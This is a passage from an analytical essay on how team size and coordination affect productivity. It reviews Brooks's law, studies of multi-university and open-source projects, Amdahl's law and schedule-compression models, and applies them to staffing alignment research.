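| Interactions | Instructions per person-year |
|---|---|
| Very few | 10,000 |
| Some | 5,000 |
| Many | 1,500 |

Aron sorted the systems in the table by interactions among programmers and among the parts of the system together, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of communication. A system whose parts interact heavily is harder to design even for someone working alone. The gap is also too wide for communication alone to explain, because programmers on the most interactive systems would have had to spend at least 85% of their time on it.

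Other figures that Brooks collected make that hard to believe. Charles Portman, a software manager at the British computer company ICL, had his teams keep daily logs, which showed that they spent half the working week on programming and debugging. The other half went on everything else, including meetings, paperwork, broken machines, unrelated jobs and sickness. An unpublished study from 1964 put productive time at only 27%, but that still leaves 73% for all the interruptions together, which is less than 85%.

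Brooks discussed similar data from John Harr of Bell Laboratories on four programs of about the same size. The two control programs had 50 and 36 units, and programmers produced about 600 words of code per person-year on them. The two language translators had 13 and 15 units, and programmers produced about 2,200 words per person-year. Brooks himself asked whether the control programs needed more people because they were more complicated, or took more work because managers had assigned more people to them. He thought nobody could be sure, though the control programs were certainly more complex.

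Data on people working alone suggest that complexity accounts for a good part of the lower productivity on larger programs. In a study by Sackman, Erikson and Grant, a single programmer took less than a quarter as long to write a program of half the size. Output per hour was more than twice as high on the smaller program, though neither program required communication within a team.

To separate the two explanations, researchers need to observe the coordination itself. Gote, Scholtes and Schweitzer (2019) tried to do this in *Analysing Time-Stamped Co-Editing Networks in Software Development Teams using git2net* by recording who rewrote whose code. This led them to see coordination as a key driver of the Ringelmann effect, the fall in average output per person as a group grows.

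### Research across universities

Conway counted a scientific theory as a system too, made of smaller theories that have to fit each other as well as the facts. Researchers are less able than programmers to settle the interfaces between the parts in advance. Two groups can agree on a data format before they start, but they can't know what the first experiment will show, and the result may make the second group's half of the project pointless.

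In a 2005 study, Jonathon Cummings and Sara Kiesler examined how research projects cope with this, using 62 collaborations that a US National Science Foundation programme supported in 1998 and 1999. Projects whose lead investigators came from more disciplines reported as many good outcomes as the others, but those with investigators from more universities reported fewer and were less well coordinated. Bringing distant colleagues together in person helped slightly.

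A later, larger study, *Coordination costs and project outcomes in multi-university collaborations* (Cummings and Kiesler, 2007), examined 491 projects funded by the same agency, with outcomes that included new knowledge, new tools and the training of students. Projects did better when the investigators divided responsibility for tasks and passed knowledge to each other. Projects with more universities did less of this and had fewer good outcomes. Using a mediation analysis, which tests whether one factor accounts for the link between two others, Cummings and Kiesler found that insufficient coordination explained why projects with more universities did worse.

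The multi-university projects did worse because people coordinated too little, whereas large teams in the output model lose output because everyone spends so much time keeping in touch. Both problems arise when there are more links than people can comfortably maintain, but a manager who knew only the pairwise formula might respond by cutting meetings, which would probably have been a mistake for these projects.

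The evidence for cause and effect isn't strong, though. Nobody assigned projects to one university or several at random, and investigators may choose partners at other universities when a problem is unusually hard. Coordination may also be partly a result of success, since people have more to tell each other when the work is going well.

In 2008 Cummings and Kiesler went back to the data from the larger study and compared 3,911 pairs of collaborators. Pairs who had already done a project together had stronger working ties, and distance and differences in discipline harmed them less. In terms of the model, people who know each other have a lower c. It's also possible that people who work well together choose to do so again.

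The closest thing to a later replication is *Group Heterogeneity Increases the Risks of Large Group Size* (2013), which has the same lead author. Cummings and colleagues counted the publications and citations of 549 research groups before their projects began and again five to nine years later. Larger groups produced more in total, but each extra person added less when the members came from more disciplines or more institutions. The 2005 study had found no penalty for mixing disciplines, but the two results are compatible because a small mixed group can do well even if a large one struggles.

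Harvard Business Review's *Smaller, More-Homogeneous Research Groups Are More Productive per Researcher* (2013) reports that in groups that mixed disciplines, output per researcher was 42% lower with 13 people than with five. At that lower rate, 13 people still publish about 50% more in total than five, so each of the eight extra members added, on average, about a third of what a member of the smaller group produced.

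If links between pairs caused the whole drop, each link would take about 4.3% of a researcher's time, and members of the larger groups would spend just over half the week keeping in touch, which seems too high. Larger groups may also have more students and part-time members, and a count of papers doesn't show whether a large group was attempting something more ambitious. Communication probably caused some of the loss, since people in large mixed groups complained about it in interviews, along with a lack of familiarity and personal chemistry with their colleagues.

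### Communication in alignment projects

Alignment research as a field avoids most pairwise communication, because people on separate projects have little to coordinate. The 300 or so researchers in the old estimate form 44,850 pairs, but if they work in 60 independent groups of five, only 600 of those pairs have to work together. The group leads could not all stay in close touch. If each link took 2% of a lead's time, keeping up with the other 59 would take 118% of it. They have to rely on papers, talks and a few close contacts, and will sometimes miss that another group is already doing the same work.

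Within a project, communication overhead depends on whether the work can be divided into parts with lasting boundaries. Much empirical work can be divided this way. For example, a collection of safety tests can have a fixed interface, where each test takes a model and returns a score, so someone can add a test without speaking to the people who wrote the others. A team of 25 doing this kind of work could come close to the 22.6 of the five small groups.

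Dividing the work between groups is harder when the team is still working out what to measure. Suppose one group is developing a way for people to supervise a model that is better than they are at some task, and another is building the test of whether it works. If the test turns out to reward answers that only look honest, both groups may have to start again, and so may anyone who was relying on their results. Suppose that each time this happens, everyone on the team of 25 has to coordinate with everyone else again for a month. If it happens every four months, average output falls from 22.6 to 20.2. If it happens every other month, output falls to 17.8. These figures don't include the work that is thrown away.

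For conceptual work there may be no useful boundary, because each person has to follow the whole argument to contribute to it. If following a colleague's thinking takes six hours a week, c is 0.15 and output peaks at four people, who together produce 2.2 people's worth of work. Adding a fifth reduces the total. A funder with money for twenty such researchers would do better to support five teams with different approaches than one large team, provided there are five people able to lead them.

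Projects that span several organisations face the problem that Cummings and Kiesler found, and may also face one that more meetings can't fix. *Collaboration structure, communication media, and problems in scientific work teams* (2007), a survey of scientists in four fields, groups information security with cultural differences rather than with coordination problems. An AI company that keeps its models confidential limits what its staff can tell outside partners, however much time they set aside to talk. A written division of responsibility and regular exchanges of results take little effort and would probably help. So would choosing partners who have worked together before, but a fast-growing field has few of them.

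## Team size and output in open-source software

If coordination between each pair of colleagues takes up a fixed share of working time, a team's total output should peak at some size and then fall. Open-source projects are a good place to look for that peak because their public repositories record every change with its author and time. A researcher can therefore count how many people worked on a project in a given period and how much code they changed.

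Two research groups at ETH Zurich studied how team size affects output in open-source software and reached opposite conclusions. Didier Sornette's group found that output grew faster than team size. Ingo Scholtes's group found a strong Ringelmann effect, with output per person falling steeply as teams grew.

### Output that grows faster than the team

In *How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum*, Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014) studied 164 projects with 5 to 1,678 contributors each. They divided each project's history into five-day windows and compared the number of commits (sets of changes saved to the repository) in each window with the number of developers who made them. On average, commits grew as the number of active developers to the power 4/3, so twice as many developers made about 2.5 times as many commits. For the Apache Web Server, the exponent was about 1.5.

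There are two proposed explanations for why total commits grow faster than the number of developers. One is that commits lead to more commits, as when someone adds a feature, a second person fixes a bug in it and a third builds on it. The other is that a few developers contribute far more than everyone else, and a larger group is more likely to include one of them. Suppose the chance that a developer makes more than r commits falls as 1/r^μ, with μ below 1. The typical total for c developers then grows as c^(1/μ). For Apache, μ was about 0.92, which gives an exponent of only 1.09, so exceptional contributors probably explain only part of the observed exponent of 1.5.

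If one developer's commits prompt others to commit, hiring a developer also makes colleagues more productive. If exceptional people account for the pattern instead, most new developers add an ordinary amount, and the gain comes from occasionally hiring someone who adds a great deal.

Release schedules could also explain the pattern. A developer counts as active only in a window in which they commit something. Just before a release, more people commit and each commits more often, so commits would rise faster than the number of active developers even if developers had no effect on one another. Sornette and colleagues acknowledged another bias in their choice of projects, which had survived and done well. The effect also weakened in larger projects, and they associated it with projects of no more than 30 to 40 developers.

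Murić, Abeliuk and colleagues (2019), in *Collaboration Drives Individual Productivity*, found something similar in small groups on GitHub, a website that hosts repositories. They counted pushes (uploads of one or more commits to the shared repository) during the first three months of 4.7 million repositories. In groups of up to 20, pushes per member grew in proportion to group size raised to the power 0.28. Members of two-person groups made about 15 pushes each and members of ten-person groups about 22, so five times as many people made more than seven times as many pushes. The effect faded beyond about ten people.

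Murić and colleagues compared the same person's work in groups of different sizes, because more active developers might prefer larger projects. A person made about 4.4 more pushes for each extra collaborator in groups of one to six, and 0.8 more in groups of 15 to 20. This comparison controls for fixed differences between people, but not for how they divide their time. Developers may put more hours into their most promising projects, which also attract more collaborators. Some of those hours would come from their other projects, so the extra pushes in larger groups don't necessarily mean that anyone did more work overall.

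Pushes are also an awkward measure for comparing groups with individuals. Programmers in a group have a reason to push more often, because their colleagues can't use the work until it reaches the shared repository, whereas a lone programmer can save up a week's work and push it all at once.

### A strong Ringelmann effect

Scholtes's group studied 58 projects with more than 30,000 developers in total. They chose from the 100 most popular projects on GitHub, keeping only those with at least a year of activity and more than 50 active developers. Besides commits, they measured edit distance, the number of characters someone would have to add, delete or replace to turn the old code into the new. Maillart and Sornette (2016), who are parties to the dispute, compared the group's approach with their own in detail in *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*.

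Team size here means the number of developers who had committed in the previous 295 days, because a developer who had gone longer without committing had less than a 10% chance of returning. Output per team member fell as team size to the power −0.75 for commits and −0.86 for edited characters. Total output is output per person times the number of people, so it grew as team size to the power 0.25 for commits and 0.14 for edited characters. On these figures, doubling the team raised total commits by 19% and total edited characters by 10%.

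| Study | Who counts as the team | Output | Doubling the team multiplies output by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sornette and colleagues | Anyone who committed in the same 5 days | Commits | 2.5 |
| Murić and colleagues | Anyone who pushed in the first 3 months | Pushes | 2.4 |
| Scholtes's group | Anyone who committed in the last 295 days | Commits over 7 days | 1.2 |
| Scholtes's group | Anyone who committed in the last 295 days | Characters edited over 7 days | 1.1 |

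The results depend heavily on who counts as part of the team. Under the 295-day rule, someone who fixes one bug in January still counts in September, and lowers the average output per developer all that time. When Scholtes's group instead counted only developers active that week, the exponents shrank to −0.24 and −0.36.

For example, suppose that five core developers make 40 commits each, and 45 casual contributors then join and make two each. Total commits rise from 200 to 290, while the average per person falls from 40 to 5.8. Total output grows as team size to the power of 0.16, about what Scholtes's group found, even though nobody has slowed down or spent time coordinating. The group still found a decline after excluding people who had committed only once, but that filter would not remove any of the 45 casual contributors in this example.

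The groups also disagreed about how to measure output. Scholtes's group objected to counting commits because every active developer has made at least one, so the total can never be lower than the headcount. They concluded that the total must grow at least in proportion to the team. Maillart and Sornette showed that this doesn't follow. If the most active developer makes 10 commits and the jth most active makes 10/√j, a team of 5 makes 32 commits and a team of 25 makes 86, so five times as many developers make only 2.7 times as many commits. Maillart and Sornette objected to edit distance because a small edit that fixes a security hole can be worth more than a large one.

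### Why the methods disagree

Sornette's and Scholtes's groups both suggested that they had reached different answers because they had studied different projects, one mostly small and the other all large. In *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, Gut and Goldman (2024) ran each group's method on the other's projects and found that the choice of method mattered more than the choice of projects. With Sornette's method, output still grew faster than the team in 55 of Scholtes's 58 projects. With Scholtes's method, it grew more slowly than the team in 130 of the 159 projects that Gut and Goldman could trace from Sornette's sample.

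Gut and Goldman found a source of bias on each side. Sornette's group had averaged the slopes from successive 250-day periods, and Gut and Goldman could reproduce the averages only by leaving out slopes that were not significantly different from zero at the 1% level. Such slopes tend to come from periods in which output hardly rose with the number of developers, so leaving them out raises the average. When Gut and Goldman put them back, the number of projects in which output grew more slowly than the team rose from 4 to 30.

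The bias in Scholtes's method probably came from code written before a project joined GitHub. Developers who move an existing program there may upload years of work in the first few days, when the recorded team is tiny. That team then appears extraordinarily productive, and later, larger teams look worse by comparison. Leaving out each project's first 330 days raised the number of projects with faster-than-proportional growth from 29 to 76.

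Before these corrections, output grew faster than the team in 99% of Sornette's projects and none of Scholtes's. Correcting both methods and applying them to both sets of projects reduced the gap from 99 percentage points to 49. On much the same projects, output still grew faster than the team in about 85% of them by one method and about 37% by the other. The length of the window for counting the team may explain some of the remaining gap, though Gut and Goldman left that for future work. Neither window gives the number of people a manager would have on the payroll, because a five-day window omits people who were working but didn't commit that week, and a 295-day window includes people who have left.

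### A sample across all team sizes

*Big Data = Big Insights?* (Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues, 2022) is the most careful attempt to settle the question. Scholtes was a co-author, so the team was not neutral, but they tried to deal with several of the problems above. They started with a database of more than 125 million repositories and discarded copies, one-person projects and repositories that weren't really software, such as "clocks" that update themselves with a new commit every second. Only about 1.4% of the repositories were original, collaborative projects.

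In the pool of open-source projects that Gote and colleagues sampled, 59% had two to four developers, and only 28 projects had more than 871. A simple random sample would have contained almost no large teams, so they sorted the projects into ten size bands, each covering teams about twice as large as the one before. They drew 28 projects from each band and removed the unsuitable ones, which left 201 projects with teams of 2 to 1,711 people. Together, these projects had over 100,000 developers and more than three million commits.

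They divided each project's history into 42-week windows and counted the team and its output over the same window, which gave 1,188 observations. They used eight measures of output:

- the number of commits
- lines added, modified or deleted
- characters modified
- the change in lines of actual code, leaving out comments
- the change in tokens, the individual names and symbols in the code
- the change in the number of functions
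- the change in cyclomatic complexity, the number of separate paths through the code
- Halstead effort, a formula that estimates the work behind a piece of code from how many symbols it has and how varied they are.

The measures based on code content also counted removing code as output, since simplifying a program is useful work. Six of the eight measures had correlations above 0.9 with each other, so agreement among the eight is weaker evidence than agreement among eight independent measures would be.

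Output per person fell with team size on every measure. When team size was the only explanatory variable, doubling a team was associated with an estimated 13 to 21% less output per person. The estimated drop was 22 to 30% when Gote and colleagues held constant how many colleagues' code a developer edited on average and what share of developers' edits were to code that someone else had written.

When a team doubles in size and each person produces 70 to 78% as much, total output is 1.40 to 1.56 times as large. If total output grows as nᵃ, where n is the number of people, then a lies between log₂ 1.40 and log₂ 1.56, or about 0.49 and 0.64. A team ten times as large would produce 3.1 to 4.4 times as much. Under this formula, one more person adds the average member's output multiplied by a, which is roughly half to two thirds of that average. Returns therefore diminish, but they would be negative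 only if output per person fell by more than half with each doubling.

However, a curve of this shape can't show a peak, because it either rises forever or falls forever. Gote and colleagues also fitted curves that could bend. Without the two controls, these curves imply that total output rises across nearly the whole range on most measures, but peaks at around 500 people when measured by Halstead effort. With the controls, the bend almost disappears. A peak in the hundreds is therefore possible, but the evidence for it is weak. That is far more than the 25 people at which output peaked in the pairwise model when each link took 2% of working time, which suggests that most people on large projects have little to do with each other.

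The smaller estimate, a 13 to 21% drop in output per developer when a team doubles, may be a better guide for a manager who is thinking of enlarging a team. It comes from the analysis without controls, where doubling a team was associated with 1.58 to 1.74 times the total output, which is still a diminishing return. With the controls, the analysis compares teams that differ in size but collaborate in the same way, whereas a team that grows usually changes how it collaborates. Developers in larger teams edit the code of more colleagues, at least until the team reaches about 50 people, and developers who edit more colleagues' code produce more. The first control, the number of these colleagues, is also partly a measure of output, because someone who makes more edits will touch more people's code.

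Headcount alone is a poor predictor of a particular team's output per person. It explained less than 15% of the variance, and small teams of similar size differed by factors of up to about 10,000. Adding the two collaboration measures raised the explained share to around half. The rest might reflect differences in the people, the difficulty of the program or how many hours a week volunteers could spare, none of which the regressions included.

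Gote and colleagues also offered an explanation for other researchers' positive results. Among teams whose developers have the same number of contacts, output per person falls with size. But as a small team grows, its developers gain contacts, and more contacts are associated with higher output. In a sample of mostly small teams, the second pattern can hide the first, so output per person appears to rise with size. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group reverses when the groups are combined. It could account for the results of Murić and colleagues, who studied only groups of up to 20. It doesn't explain why Sornette's method gave a positive result for 55 projects with more than 50 developers each.

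### Editing other people's code

People in larger teams might produce less partly because they spend more time changing code they didn't write. In their earlier work on who rewrote whose code, Gote and colleagues compared how fast developers edited their own code with how fast they edited other people's in six projects, including Linux and Bitcoin. They allowed for the complexity of the code, the developer's experience on the project and lasting differences between individuals. Developers were 14% faster on their own code in FFmpeg, a video-processing tool, over 25% faster in Linux and 128% faster in igraph, a small library for analysing networks.

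The measure of speed is rough because it divides the size of an edit by the time since the developer's previous commit, which includes meals, sleep and other work. This should mostly average out over many commits. One would also expect the slowdown if people need time to understand someone else's reasoning before they can safely change anything.

The 201 projects show the same pattern. The coefficients imply that developers made about 10% fewer commits and changed 17% fewer characters when the share of edits to other people's code was ten percentage points higher.

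Still, this slowdown can't explain most of the decline in large teams. If developers are 25% faster on their own code, switching from editing only their own code to editing only other people's lowers their output by 20%, which is the most they can lose this way in a team of any size. But output per person falls by 22 to 30% with every doubling of team size, so it is 56 to 69% lower in a team of 100 than in a team of 10. Even igraph's much larger gap would lower output by at most 56%. Gote and colleagues also found the decline after holding the share of edits to other people's code constant. Other factors must contribute too, such as time spent on discussion, code review and waiting for colleagues, and the growing number of casual contributors.

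Giving each part of a program a clear owner, which Parnas's modules make easier, should help a small team more than a large one, because each person's code is likely to be a small part of the whole in a team of 100.

### Repeating the analysis

In *Oops!...I did it again*, Hoess, Paradis and colleagues (2025) tested whether findings like these depend on the software that researchers use to extract data from repositories. They repeated the 2022 analysis on ten of its projects with four tools. Output per person fell with team size in every case, and the correlation between team size and commits per person differed by at most 0.04 between tools.

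The collaboration measures were much less stable. Three tools showed that developers with more contacts produced more, and the fourth showed the opposite, probably because it doesn't record who changed whose code. The 22 to 30% range depends on holding contacts constant, so a different tool might have given a different range.

The size of the decline also depended on the measure of output. The next table converts the slopes that Hoess and colleagues reported without controls into the effect of doubling team size on total output.

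| Output | Original data, ten projects | Four tools |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | 1.46 times | 1.38 to 1.45 times |
| Functions | 1.39 times | 1.04 to 1.07 times |
| Halstead effort | 1.57 times | 0.86 to 0.98 times |

The old and new results agree when output is measured in commits. When output is measured in functions, doubling the team hardly raises it. When it is measured in Halstead effort, doubling the team lowers it, which would be a negative return. But there were only ten projects, and for two of the four tools the Halstead result is within one standard error of no change.

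The choice of tool doesn't explain the gap between the old and new figures, because one of the four tools was git2net, which Gote and colleagues had used themselves, and its results were also far from the originals. A more likely cause is the code for calculating the measures. Part of the original code was missing, and Hoess and colleagues rebuilt that part with help from one of the original researchers. Until someone finds out what changed, the claim that returns diminish without turning negative is reasonably secure for commits but much less so for measures of what the code contains.

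### Why these studies don't test Brooks's law

Hoess and colleagues treated falling output per person as support for Brooks's law, but the law is about delay, and repositories seldom record when a project was meant to finish. A proper test would compare late projects that added people with similar late projects that didn't, which none of these researchers did.

Most people on these projects also chose to be there. Maillart and Sornette emphasized that open-source contributors pick their own tasks and that little hierarchy exists to make them contribute. A volunteer who finds nothing useful to do usually leaves, while an employee in the same position stays on the team and needs a task. People also tend to join projects that are already going well. Both differences make adding people look better in open source than it would be on a late commercial project. But many volunteers give only a few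 hours, so a full-time employee would probably add more than the average open-source newcomer. It isn't clear which bias is larger.

The amount of code is a particularly bad measure for testing Brooks's argument. Suppose a newcomer writes 500 lines containing a serious mistake, and a veteran spends two days rewriting them. Edit distance counts both the original lines and the replacements as output, whereas Brooks would have counted the newcomer's lines and the veteran's two days as losses. If two people unknowingly write the same function, it also counts twice. Total output could therefore keep rising on these measures while a project fell further behind schedule.

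Commit counts are also an imperfect measure of output. Gote and colleagues report that earlier research found only a weak correlation between commit-based rankings of developers and their team leaders' rankings.

### What this implies for research

Research output is even harder to count, and the obvious substitutes can mislead in the same way. *A collaborative path to scientific discovery* (2021) examined projects in which people worked together on scientific problems through blogs. The number of posts per day grew as the number of participants to the power 1.46, so twice as many people wrote about 2.75 times as many posts. The paper presents this as evidence of collective intelligence, but many of those posts may be communication overhead, and a count of posts can't show whether the extra discussion solved a problem sooner.

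In alignment research, the repository results apply best to teams that maintain shared software, such as a library of safety tests. For such a team, an exponent of 0.49 to 0.64 is a reasonable first guess at how the amount of code will grow with staff. It doesn't predict how fast the team will learn whether its tests measure the right thing. If a researcher discovers that they don't and deletes three months of code, that week's work may be the most valuable of the year. The deletion would count as one commit, and measured by edit distance it would be a large amount of output, the same as if the researcher had deleted the code by mistake.

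The exponent also shouldn't be applied to alignment research as a whole, where most people work on separate projects. Growth economists estimate a different exponent, λ, for entire fields. All of these repository data come from around 2020 or earlier, before AI agents wrote much code. Gut and Goldman listed commits by bots and AI agents as an unsolved problem for this kind of research. A developer who uses agents can now produce far more code than one who doesn't, so differences in how people use agents could easily outweigh the effect of team size.

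## Work that has to be done in sequence

A team can produce more code every week and still not finish sooner, because some steps can't start until others are done. This is why Brooks said that the length of a project depends on its sequential constraints, and the number of people it can use depends on how many independent subtasks it has.

Suppose a program needs two months of design, then six modules that each take one person three months, then two months of testing. One person working alone needs 22 months. Six people can write all the modules at once and finish in seven months, and a seventh person would have nothing to do. Three, four or five people all need ten months, because at least one of them has to write a second module.

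Brooks thought that sequential constraints affected testing more than any other part of a software schedule. Nobody can test the whole system until the parts exist, and one bug often hides another. The time testing takes depends on the number and subtlety of the errors, and programmers usually expect fewer than they find. Few of the conventionally planned projects Brooks examined had allotted half the schedule to testing, but most ended up spending that much, and many were on time until system testing began.

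A long sequence of tasks is also likely to be delayed at some point. If each of ten tasks independently has an 80% chance of finishing on time, the chance that all ten do is about 11%. Adding people can speed up a late task only if the work can be divided among them.

### Amdahl's law

Computer designers face the same limit when they try to speed up a program by running it on many processors. Gene Amdahl, who worked with Brooks on the System/360 hardware, made the argument in 1967, and engineers now call the resulting formula Amdahl's law. Let s be the share of a job that nobody can divide, and let the whole job take one worker one unit of time. Then n workers need s for the sequential part and (1 − s)/n for the rest, so

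speed-up = 1/(s + (1 − s)/n).

When a tenth of the work must be done in sequence (s = 0.1), ten workers are 5.3 times as fast as one, and a hundred are 9.2 times as fast. No number of workers can be more than 10 times as fast, because adding people doesn't shorten the sequential tenth. If the job would take one person 100 months, ten people finish in 19 months and a hundred in 10.9. The larger team saves about eight months, but its employer pays for 1,090 person-months instead of 190.

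Once a team is large, shortening the sequential part helps far more than hiring. Adding a second hundred workers raises the speed-up from 9.2 to 9.6, while halving the time the sequential part takes raises it from 9.2 to 17.

Brooks's scheduling rule gives a rough estimate of s for a software project that already has a normal team. If extra people can share only the coding, which takes a sixth of the schedule, they can make the project at most 1.2 times as fast. If they can also share the component testing, the limit is about 1.7 times.

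### The 25% limit

Bertrand Meyer, in *A theorem of software engineering* (2019), thinks Boehm's limit on how far a schedule can shrink deserves to be much better known than Brooks's law. He calls it a theorem, though he acknowledges it is empirical rather than logical. In his version, a competent manager with a sound estimate can shorten the schedule by spending more on staff, but never by more than 25%.

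Meyer took the limit from a chart in a 2006 book by McConnell, which plots cost against schedule for several published studies and cost models. The curves show different costs for a shorter schedule, but none extends past a 25% reduction. Meyer also dismissed Brooks's law as a description of bad management. But the law is compatible with the 25% limit, because the limit concerns how many people to plan for, and Brooks was writing about people who join after the plan has failed.

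The extra effort needed to shorten a schedule is much less certain than the limit on how far it can be shortened. *Tradeoffs Between Schedule and Effort* (2009), an excerpt from McConnell's book, gives rules of thumb from Lawrence Putnam's software estimation model. *Effect of Schedule Compression on Project Effort*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, describes COCOMO II, the successor to Boehm's original cost model. The last column of the table is a calculation from Amdahl's law that assumes three quarters of the normal schedule can't shrink and everyone stays on the payroll throughout.

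| Cut in schedule | Extra effort, Putnam | Extra effort, COCOMO II | Extra effort, Amdahl's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25% | – | 19% |
| 10% | 50% | – | 50% |
| 15% | 100% | 14% | 113% |
| 25% | – | 43% | impossible |

Putnam's figures are close to what Amdahl's law predicts, so waiting for sequential steps could account for all the extra effort needed to shorten a schedule. The match may be a coincidence, though, because Putnam's figures also fit a rule in which effort rises as the inverse fourth power of the schedule. That rule sets no minimum schedule. Under it, a manager could halve the schedule with 16 times the effort, which means 32 times as many people. Under COCOMO II, the same 15% cut in the schedule takes about one-seventh as much extra effort as it does in Putnam's figures.

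The evidence for the limit is also weaker than Meyer's word suggests, partly because the designers of the models built the limit in, so agreement between the models isn't independent evidence for it. COCOMO II's developers calibrated it on 161 industry projects, but its scale for schedule pressure ends at 75% of the normal schedule, so it can't describe shorter schedules. *Effect of Schedule Compression on Project Effort in COCOMO II Model* extends the scale for projects that need a larger cut. SEER-SEM, a commercial model, calculates a minimum time and treats anything shorter as impossible.

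Yang and colleagues compared the actual durations of the 161 projects with the model's predictions. The people supplying the data had reported a normal schedule for 99 of the projects, but 19 of these took less than 77% of the predicted time, and 30 took at least 22% longer than predicted. Yang and colleagues concluded that people are bad at judging how compressed their schedules are. But a model with errors this large can't show exactly how far a schedule can be compressed. A project that finishes in 70% of the predicted time may have had an exceptional team, or the prediction may have been too long.

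Even the normal schedule depends on which formula is used. QSM's *The Impossible Region, Revisited* compares Boehm's cube-root formula with Putnam's 1978 formula, which has a coefficient of 2.15 instead of 2.5. Putnam's normal schedule is therefore 14% shorter, so a project that follows it is more than halfway from Boehm's normal schedule to his limit.

Yang and colleagues' data also suggest that COCOMO II underestimates the extra effort needed to meet a compressed schedule. The model's standard allowance for the most severe compression is 43%. About a dozen projects reported compression that severe, and their median effort was 94% above what the model predicted without the allowance. In a later version of the database, it was 62% above.

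The data don't support calling 25% a constant, but the limit is still useful for planning. A manager who needs a project in half its estimated time should cut features instead of hiring, whether the shortest possible schedule is 70% or 80% of the estimate.

### Large teams that saved a week

Some of Putnam's other data suggest that the gains can run out long before 25%. He sorted about 500 business projects, averaging 57,000 lines of code, into five groups by team size. Schedules shortened as team size rose from two or three people to about four, and again from four to about six. But teams of 9 to 11 took longer and used more effort than teams of 5 to 7. Teams of 15 to 20 took no longer than teams of 9 to 11 but used far more effort. *Tradeoffs Between Schedule and Effort* recommends no more than seven people for projects of this kind.

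QSM, which sells Putnam's model as an estimation tool called SLIM, used its database of over 13,000 completed projects to compare teams of fewer than five people with teams of more than 20. For an information system of 100,000 lines, a typical team of 32 used 178 person-months and a team of four used 24.5. The large team finished about a week earlier but produced more than five times as many defects, and QSM thinks that fixing them used up the time the extra people had saved.

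In a separate analysis of large projects, QSM examined Brooks's law and concluded that it was "hard to tell" whether adding staff to a late project makes it later. Large teams didn't take notably longer than average. On small projects they finished in the average time or less, but this advantage disappeared by 100,000 lines of code. They cost three times the average for systems of 50,000 lines and almost eight times the average for systems of a million.

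QSM's business depends on managers distrusting their own estimates, so it has a reason to publicize expensive mistakes. A more serious problem with the comparison is that nobody assigned the teams at random. Managers put more people on projects that are difficult or already in trouble, and two systems with the same number of lines can be very different jobs. The four-person teams wrote about 4,000 lines per person per month, or nearly 200 every working day, which is fast enough to suggest that their programs were simpler or reused a lot of code. Some of the sevenfold difference in effort is probably due to differences between the projects rather than team size.

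QSM's explanation is still plausible. Amdahl's law assumes that the sequential part stays the same however many people share the rest, but if more people create more defects, the final round of testing gets longer as the team grows. For example, suppose a job takes one person 1,000 days, 100 of them sequential, and each additional person adds one day of testing at the end. Ten people finish in 199 days and 30 people in 159, the shortest possible time. A hundred people need 208 days, which is longer than ten people need.

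### Soares's model of alignment research

Nate Soares has applied similar reasoning to alignment. In his toy model, aligning an artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI system with roughly the breadth of human abilities) takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be divided into five-year pieces. The other 100 consist of four pieces that take 25 years each, no matter how many people are available. The work therefore takes at least 25 years.

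Although a tenth of the work is sequential, the greatest possible speed-up is 40 times rather than 10, because the four long pieces can be done at the same time. Forty people are enough to achieve this. Four spend 25 years on the long pieces, while the other 36 each complete five short ones. More people would finish the short pieces sooner, but the project would still take 25 years.

Soares used the model to criticize researchers who defend work that makes AI more capable on the grounds that it also helps with alignment. Suppose AGI is 26 years away, and a project completes all 900 person-years of the divisible work but brings AGI two years closer. The project looks worthwhile when measured in person-years, but it leaves only 24 years for the indivisible work, which takes 25, so alignment comes too late.

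He also suggested a more realistic version of the divisible part, in which 1,800 people work for ten years and a tenth of them do the job correctly half the time. Each person then contributes an average of a twentieth of a useful person-year per year. At that rate, the roughly 300 researchers in the old estimate would need 60 years for the divisible part alone, and finishing it in 25 years would take 720 people. So even if Soares is right about the long pieces, a field of roughly 300 could have good reason to hire.

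As a rule of thumb, he thinks work close to observing how current systems behave divides well, because many people can make observations at once. His clearest example is many researchers using good transparency tools to study how one AI system thinks. He thinks work that depends on having the right concepts divides badly, because technical fields often grow up around slightly wrong ideas, and replacing them can take a new generation trained in those ideas but not attached to them. If alignment needs three rounds of this, even a huge field couldn't complete them in five years.

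The model assumes the length of the pieces, which nobody has measured. Soares called the model simplified and said 25 years seemed fast to him. The finishing time depends heavily on the length of the longest piece. If the total stays at 1,000 person-years, a hundred people can finish in ten years when the longest piece takes ten, and two hundred can finish in five when it takes five.

Soares draws his evidence from history, citing general relativity, Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, and the development of analysis and quantum physics. These cases show that important concepts sometimes took many years to develop, but not that they had to. Few people were working on some of them, and slow progress may only mean that nobody was in a hurry. Wartime engineering isn't a good comparison either. Large programmes have produced new technology very quickly, but their engineers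 usually knew what they were trying to build, and Soares's point is that alignment researchers don't yet.

People may also be unable to tell in advance which pieces will take longest. Observing current systems could show that a concept they had planned to spend decades on doesn't matter, or that they need one nobody had thought of. In that case, some of the work that can be divided among people has to come first.

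### Starting before the previous step ends

Paul Christiano, who worked on alignment at OpenAI at the time, doubted that safety research is harder to split into parallel work than other AI research. This matters because Soares's example assumes a project that shortens the path to AGI while helping only with the divisible part of alignment. If the path to AGI also consists of long sequential pieces, many projects that make AI more capable won't bring AGI closer, and the two years in Soares's example may not be lost.

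Christiano's work, as he describes it, also has fewer steps that depend on earlier ones. In 80,000 Hours' *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions* (2018), he said his team wanted to build systems and run experiments while still working out whether the underlying scheme made sense. One of these schemes was debate, in which two AI systems argue about a question too hard for a person to answer directly, and a person judges who is right. Whether honest arguments tend to win is partly a conceptual question. Getting AI systems to debate well is mostly engineering, and anyone can test human judges by having two experts argue in front of a layperson. These three lines of work can be done in parallel, and a bad result in any of them can rule the scheme out.

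An extra person can sometimes shorten a sequence by starting the second step before the first is finished, though some of that work will be wasted. Suppose it takes a year to find out whether a scheme works in theory, half of all schemes fail, and a scheme that passes needs a year of experiments. One researcher doing these in order needs an average of three years, two for theory and one for experiments. Two people who test each scheme in theory and by experiment at the same time need an average of two years, or four person-years instead of three. This requires a candidate scheme to experiment on, and Soares is most worried about problems for which nobody has one.

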